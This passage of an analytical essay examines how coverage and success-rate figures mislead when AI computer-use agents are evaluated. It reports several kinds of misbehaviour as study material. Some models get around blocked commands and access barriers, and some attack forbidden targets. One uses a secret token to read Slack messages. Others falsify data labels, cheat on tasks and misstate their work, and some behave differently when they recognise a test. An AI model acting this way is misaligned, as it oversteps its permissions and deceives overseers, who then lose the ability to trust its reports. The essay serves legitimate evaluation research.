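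These percentages measure coverage of the code around the model, not of the agent's behaviour. The tests in all ten projects rely heavily on prepared replies instead of a real model. Such a test can show that the harness blocks a forbidden action when the model requests one, but not how often a model would request it. Even if developers covered every decision in the harness, the model's choices would remain untested. Likewise, 14.29% doesn't mean that developers have tested only a seventh of what their agents do.

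Harness faults can cause harm even when the model behaves well. Browser Use is supposed to mask passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of its actions. Xiong and colleagues found that it left secrets readable if they were in a list inside another list. The developers confirmed the fault and fixed it.

### Why one visit to a screen is not enough

Activity coverage counts a screen as covered after one visit. But one visit shows only one of the choices an agent might make there, because a language model's output varies between runs. Huo and colleagues therefore want adequacy measures to take repeated runs into account. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs on OSWorld to examine three sources of inconsistency: randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's approach between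 runs.

Average scores can hide this variation. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran computer-use agents twice on the same 278 interface tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, both pass rates were within 1.1 points of their mean, but about 25 tasks had a different outcome the second time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports larger changes. Across 50 repeated tasks, the share whose results varied ranged from 18.0% for one model to 46.0% for another. In a set of 87 tasks, the second model passed 24 at least once in five runs but only 12 every time. Running each task once would not have separated the 12 tasks it always passed from the 12 it passed only sometimes.

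Suppose an agent takes an unsafe action on 10% of its visits to a certain screen, and each visit is independent. Five visits then have a 41% chance of revealing the problem, and an evaluator needs 29 visits to reach 95%.

The chance of an unsafe action also depends on the user's instruction and the results of the agent's earlier steps, as well as the screen. When a window asks for confirmation before deleting a folder, "Delete" may be right if the user asked the agent to remove that folder, and wrong if the user asked for a backup. An agent that has already copied the files may also choose differently from one whose copying failed. In AutoElicit's results, small changes to harmless instructions were enough to lead agents into harm.

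A more useful unit of coverage would therefore combine the screen, the instruction and the history. With 20 screens, 10 instructions and 5 histories, there are 1,000 combinations, and visiting each 29 times would take 29,000 runs. At the 10 to 50 cents per episode that Saban reports, this would cost $2,900 to $14,500. Many developers could afford that, but ten instructions are a tiny sample of what users might ask.

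### Whether coverage predicts the faults a test finds

*A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that a set of tests with no checks can reach 100% code coverage. Such tests would detect a crash but not a wrong answer.

Researchers have long disagreed about how well coverage predicts fault detection in ordinary software. Much of their evidence comes from mutation analysis, which uses planted faults. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared test suites from many open source projects. Of the coverage measures it examined, the share of statements executed best predicted how many planted faults a suite would detect.

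At the same conference, Inozemtseva and Holmes objected in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014) that some earlier studies had ignored the number of tests. A larger suite usually covers more code and also finds more faults, so the two can rise together even if coverage adds little. They concluded that coverage had a moderate to high correlation with effectiveness when they ignored suite size, but usually a low to moderate one when they controlled for it (quoted in the blog It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021).

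Whether to control for test suite size depends on the question. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing suites of equal size removes much of the difference they want to measure. That comparison is useful to a team that can run only 100 tests and wants to choose the best 100. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that size is not a confounding variable and adjust for it statistically instead. Holmes and Gopinath, who worked on opposing 2014 studies, are both co-authors of the paper.

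*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds a consistently positive association between coverage and fault detection, mostly in small programs. The share of planted faults detected was a better guide than any kind of code coverage. Low coverage is therefore a good reason to keep testing, but high coverage is weak evidence that few faults remain. For example, tests for the agent harness Kimi Code ran 92.83% of its model-dependent lines but caught only 70.94% of the faults planted there.

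*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for a measure based on written instructions. The study measured how many of the requirements in a programming request a set of tests addressed, then checked whether the tests caught faults in code that a model had written. After controlling for suite size, higher coverage was associated with better fault detection. For suites of three tests on simple problems, going from no requirements covered to all of them raised the chance of catching a fault by 39 percentage points when one model measured coverage and by 15 when another did. On harder problems the gains were 7 and 9 points, and they shrank as the suites grew. But these tests examined finished code, which, unlike an agent, usually responds the same way to the same input.

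None of the four agent studies compares coverage with harmful actions by a computer-use agent, and their evidence on other failures is uneven. Bhardwaj states that higher coverage finds more faults and cites experiments as confirmation, but the results give response lengths, costs and delays and do not compare coverage with faults. In a later experiment on the cost of testing, the agents' pass rate stayed at 100%, so there were no failed tasks for better coverage to reveal. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation.

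Using FLARE, Hui and colleagues found 61 failures in real applications, 5 of which were crashes. The other three tools found only crashes. Coverage doesn't explain this difference well. In the application Workflow Designer, all four tools covered every statement, branch, permitted order of turns and expected task, yet FLARE reported six failures, LLM-Fuzzer one and the others none. FLARE's advantage probably came from checking the logs against a description of correct behaviour. In another application, Game Creator, FLARE scored 100% on every measure and found no failures, while two of the other tools caused a total of three crashes.

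Tan and colleagues also tested a different use of their labels. When an agent had failed a task and disobeyed a relevant instruction, they made that instruction more prominent and ran the task again. On average, 16.0% of the repeat attempts succeeded. Some of these successes may be luck, because agents often pass a task on one run and fail it on another, and the researchers did not rerun the tasks with the original skills for comparison.

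Xiong and colleagues have the best evidence from real faults, although it concerns only the harness. They built HarnessTester, which writes tests for the model-dependent code, and ran it on current versions of the agents. It found 122 faults, of which 88 were new and developers had confirmed 69. They also tried it on 250 faults that developers had already fixed. HarnessTester detected 43, a simplified version 15, and the best competing tools 2. The full version also raised line coverage about twice as much as the simplified one, so coverage and fault detection improved together. But the full version also prepared more realistic test conditions, which could explain both improvements. It still missed 207 of the faults, even though the researchers had told it which function or class contained each one.

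## Where the comparison with app testing holds and where it fails

Researchers have compared automated app-testing tools for more than a decade, and much of what they learned about coverage also applies to computer-use agents. The comparison fails when a test evaluates the agent's own choices.

| Point | Testing an app | Evaluating an agent | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer's skill | A poor tester opens few screens | An agent that gets lost meets few hazards | Yes |
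| Unreached states | Unopened screens produce no crash reports | Runs that never reach the hazard count as harmless | Yes |
| Denominator | The tester picks activities, methods or lines | The designer picks tasks, hazards or techniques | Yes |
| List of items | The manifest lists every activity | Nobody can list every behaviour | No |
| Roles | The tester and the app are separate | The agent explores and is also under test | No |
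| Repeated runs | The same taps usually have the same result | The same situation can lead to different choices | No |
| Recognition | An app rarely reacts to being tested | An agent may recognise a test and act differently | No |

### What the two fields share

In both fields, results depend on the explorer's skill. APE spent 58 minutes looping through OneNote's login pages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost before reaching the planted attack in 15 of 50 full runs. Newer agents get further but still don't finish every task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that the model, released in September, scored 72.6% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

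App researchers are more open about unreached states than agent evaluators are. Suppose a tester opens 30 of an app's 100 activities and three crash. The tester would report three crashes at 30% coverage, and would not claim that 97% of the activities are free of crashes, because 70 were never opened. Agent evaluators do much the same as making that claim when they count runs that never got near the hazard as safe.

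The choice of denominator can also change a result without further testing. Leaving out disabled features raised coverage of the McDonald's app by five percentage points, and leaving out one banking task cut Saban's upper bound on attack success by about 40%. Both exclusions had reasons, but readers could not have judged them from the final percentages alone.

### No manifest for behaviour

An app's manifest lists all its activities, but no equivalent file lists an agent's possible behaviours. An agent with five sensible actions at each of 12 steps could follow 5¹², or about 244 million, different sequences in a single task.

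The difference is partly one of degree, since nobody can list every screen an app might show either. But app testers have at least one dependable list, while agent evaluators have only the lists that someone chose to write, such as an agent's tools or the instructions in a skill file.

Without a complete list, an evaluator can still define a population of situations and estimate from a sample how often harm occurs in it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as this kind of estimate. The quantity being estimated is well defined only once the evaluator has specified what counts as success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and the conditions of the attack. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safety training, but the same three requirements make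 sense for agents.

For a computer-use agent, the population might be every request a company's office staff made in October. An evaluator who tested a random sample could then estimate that harm occurred in 2% of those requests, with a margin of error. That figure would have a clear meaning, but it would not show how many kinds of harmful behaviour the sample missed.

### A better agent takes a different test

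An agent both explores the app and is the subject of the test, so replacing one agent with another also changes the test. The new agent may reach later and riskier screens. The conditional unsafe rate leaves out runs in which the agent made no relevant choice, but that doesn't fully solve the problem.

Imagine two agents with identical judgement. Both choose the unsafe action at 5% of the safety-critical moments that are easy to reach and at 25% of those that are hard to reach. They differ only in how well they navigate:

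| Agent | Easy moments | Hard moments | Unsafe actions | Conditional unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak navigator | 100 | 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8.3% |
| Strong navigator | 100 | 100 | 5 + 25 = 30 | 15.0% |

The strong navigator looks nearly twice as unsafe, even though both agents would make the same choices on any given screen. An evaluator can remove this distortion by comparing the agents only at moments both reached, or by starting both at the same moments.

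OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests, each of which starts every model from the same point. One begins just after a second model has blocked a command from the agent, and the other begins after the agent has met a barrier such as an access error. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Both models started after the barrier had been reached, so differences in their skill at reaching it can't explain the gap.

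### Same situation, different choices

Two runs of a random tester differ because the tester taps different things, while the app usually responds to the same taps in the same way. But an agent can choose differently in identical situations, and a rare choice may take many runs to appear.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 1,760 runs. The same arithmetic applies to any independent runs, although this task did not test computer use.

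An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few situations or spread across all of them. Suppose two agents each take an unsafe action in 20% of runs across 100 situations. The first always fails in the same 20 situations, while the second has a 20% chance of failing in every one. With one run per situation, both produce about 20 failures. With ten runs per situation, the first agent still fails in only 20 situations, but the second fails at least once in about 89.

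Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect with 100 harmful prompts when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became far more spread out. An attacker who can keep trying would benefit from this wider spread.

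### When an agent recognises the test

Some apps check whether they are running on a simulated phone, but a developer has to write that check, and a tester can look for it in the code. An AI model may infer from any implausible detail that it is being tested, though nobody programmed it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Evaluation awareness appears to be increasing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, while scoring about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign of regression, because a test becomes more misleading when the model recognises it. That follows if recognition makes the model behave better than it otherwise would, which his summary doesn't establish.

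Apollo found that the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Because of this and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Tests drawn from real work may be harder for models to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past use, kept the earlier conversation and had GPT-6 Astra produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could.

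How often a model recognises a test doesn't show how much that recognition changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this point about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's audit examined the model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices safer or less safe, or by how much.

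*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that directly changed models' awareness of being tested, by adding a line to the start of a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial environment, and the author calls it very tentative.

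Even the 34% may be too low as an estimate of what Fable 5.2 would do if it believed the task was real. Suppose it had recognised the test in 40% of the runs without the added line, and cheated in 7% of those. Then

cheating rate when unaware = (34% − 0.4 × 7%) ÷ 0.6 = 52%

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it thinks nothing in a toy environment matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute raised the same possibility about GPT-6 Astra's attacks on simulated open source projects, because the model often considered whether the environment was real.

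When testing finds no problems, the result is therefore more ambiguous for an agent than it usually is for an app. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This warning about capabilities applies at least as strongly to behaviour, because a model can behave well in a test without hiding any ability. More runs of a test that the agent recognises would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it recognises a test.

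### The case for testing risky moments on purpose

A safety evaluator could object that wide coverage is the wrong aim, because on most screens an agent has nothing to delete, buy or leak. Harm is concentrated in a few kinds of situation, and evaluators deliberately put agents in them.

Starting the agent at safety-critical moments can greatly reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. Suppose one ordinary session in 100 contains such a moment, and the agent chooses wrongly at 5% of them. Harm then occurs in one session in 2,000. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an evaluator would need about 6,000 ordinary sessions, but only 59 runs that start at these moments.

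This is a good argument against screen coverage as a goal, since a safety evaluator doesn't need an agent to visit every page of a calculator app. But the saved effort depends on knowing in advance which moments are risky, and the 59 runs provide no evidence about hazards that nobody thought to include.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much can depend on that choice. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard security challenges and planted a tempting target that they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. The AI Security Institute also gave Astra difficult security challenges, but internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get harmful code into an open source project.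 When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

The institute can't yet tell whether Astra would have done the same if it had been sure the targets were real. The two tests also differed in several ways, but a perfect result with one kind of forbidden target did not carry over to another. OpenAI cautions that its zero comes from two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks.

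Ordinary work can also produce hazards that a designer might not list. In one of the coding tasks that OpenAI replayed, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had not clearly allowed this.

Finding such cases takes a large sample. GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags in the 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 53% chance of containing none. Past tasks also can't represent uses that nobody has tried yet. These examples show that evaluators need both deliberate tests and a broad sample of ordinary work, because each can find harm that the other misses. But the examples come from security and coding work, and they don't show what share of harmful situations evaluators' lists leave out.

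### An evaluation with 300 tasks

An invented example shows what a headline figure can conceal. An evaluator gives a computer-use agent 300 tasks, each with one hazard, and runs every task once:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The task does not run because the test environment fails | 30 |
| The agent never reaches the risky screen | 90 |
| The agent reaches it but takes neither the safe nor the unsafe action | 54 |
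| The agent takes the safe action | 112 |
| The agent takes the unsafe action | 14 |

Three different figures follow from these counts:

harmless share = (300 − 14) ÷ 300 = 95.3%

demonstrated-safe share = 112 ÷ 300 = 37.3%

conditional unsafe rate = 14 ÷ (112 + 14) = 11.1%

All three figures are correct. The 95.3% includes 174 tasks (30 + 90 + 54) in which the agent made no relevant choice, which is 61% of the tasks that ended without harm. The 37.3% is the share of the plan that produced evidence of a safe choice. An unreliable test server would lower it, so it is not an estimate of how safe the agent is.

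The 11.1% is the best description of the agent's choices, but it rests on only 126 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 18%, even assuming those tasks are a fair sample. If the agent had made a relevant choice in all 300 tasks, the unsafe share could have been anywhere from 4.7%, if all 174 missing choices were safe, to 62.7%, if all were unsafe. Neither extreme is likely, but the counts alone aren't enough to narrow the range.

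Suppose a later version of the agent reaches the risky screen and makes a relevant choice in all 270 tasks that run. If its conditional unsafe rate stays at 11.1%, it takes 30 unsafe actions and 240 safe ones. The harmless share falls from 95.3% to 90.0%, while the demonstrated-safe share rises from 37.3% to 80.0%. A developer could call the upgrade a decline or an improvement, although the agent's judgement hasn't changed.

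### What a report should state

A reader can check calculations like these only if the report contains five things:

- Each count. This means all five numbers in the table, along with the number of runs per task. OpenAI comes close to this in a test with a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% and followed the instructions in 52%, while GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. Astra's zero therefore can't be due to failing to find the board.
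- The starting state. The 90 tasks in which the agent never arrived would disappear if every run began at the risky screen. The harmless share would then measure something else.
- The list from which the evaluator drew the situations, and how. A random sample of staff requests supports a claim about those requests. Tasks that a designer wrote to be difficult support a comparison between agents, but not an estimate of how often harm occurs in normal use.
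- The stopping rule. With a limit of 15 steps, some of the 90 agents that never arrived may simply have run out of time. In an automated search, the rule should also cover how many attempts the attacker had and whether the search ended at the first success.
- The exclusions. Dropping the 30 tasks that didn't run changes the harmless share only slightly, to 256 ÷ 270 = 94.8%. But if all 30 involved banking sites, the evaluation contains no evidence about banking.

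The same details determine whether a reader can compare two attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. One is conceptual coherence, which requires the rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. In their medical example, researchers compare three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A larger trial would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

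Attack success rates often differ in the same way because evaluators allow different numbers of attempts. OpenAI and the security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra against hidden instructions and found an attack success rate of 8.5% with 15 attempts per scenario. Assuming the attempts are independent, the single-attempt rate could be as low as 0.6%, if every scenario is equally vulnerable, or as high as 8.5%, if the attack always succeeds in a few scenarios and never in the rest. A reader who compared the 8.5% with another model's single-attempt rate could easily rank the two models wrongly.

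The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures what the evaluator intended. This depends heavily on who or what judges the runs. When peralice skimmed the runs of Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because the model's account of its work looked honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's account differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.
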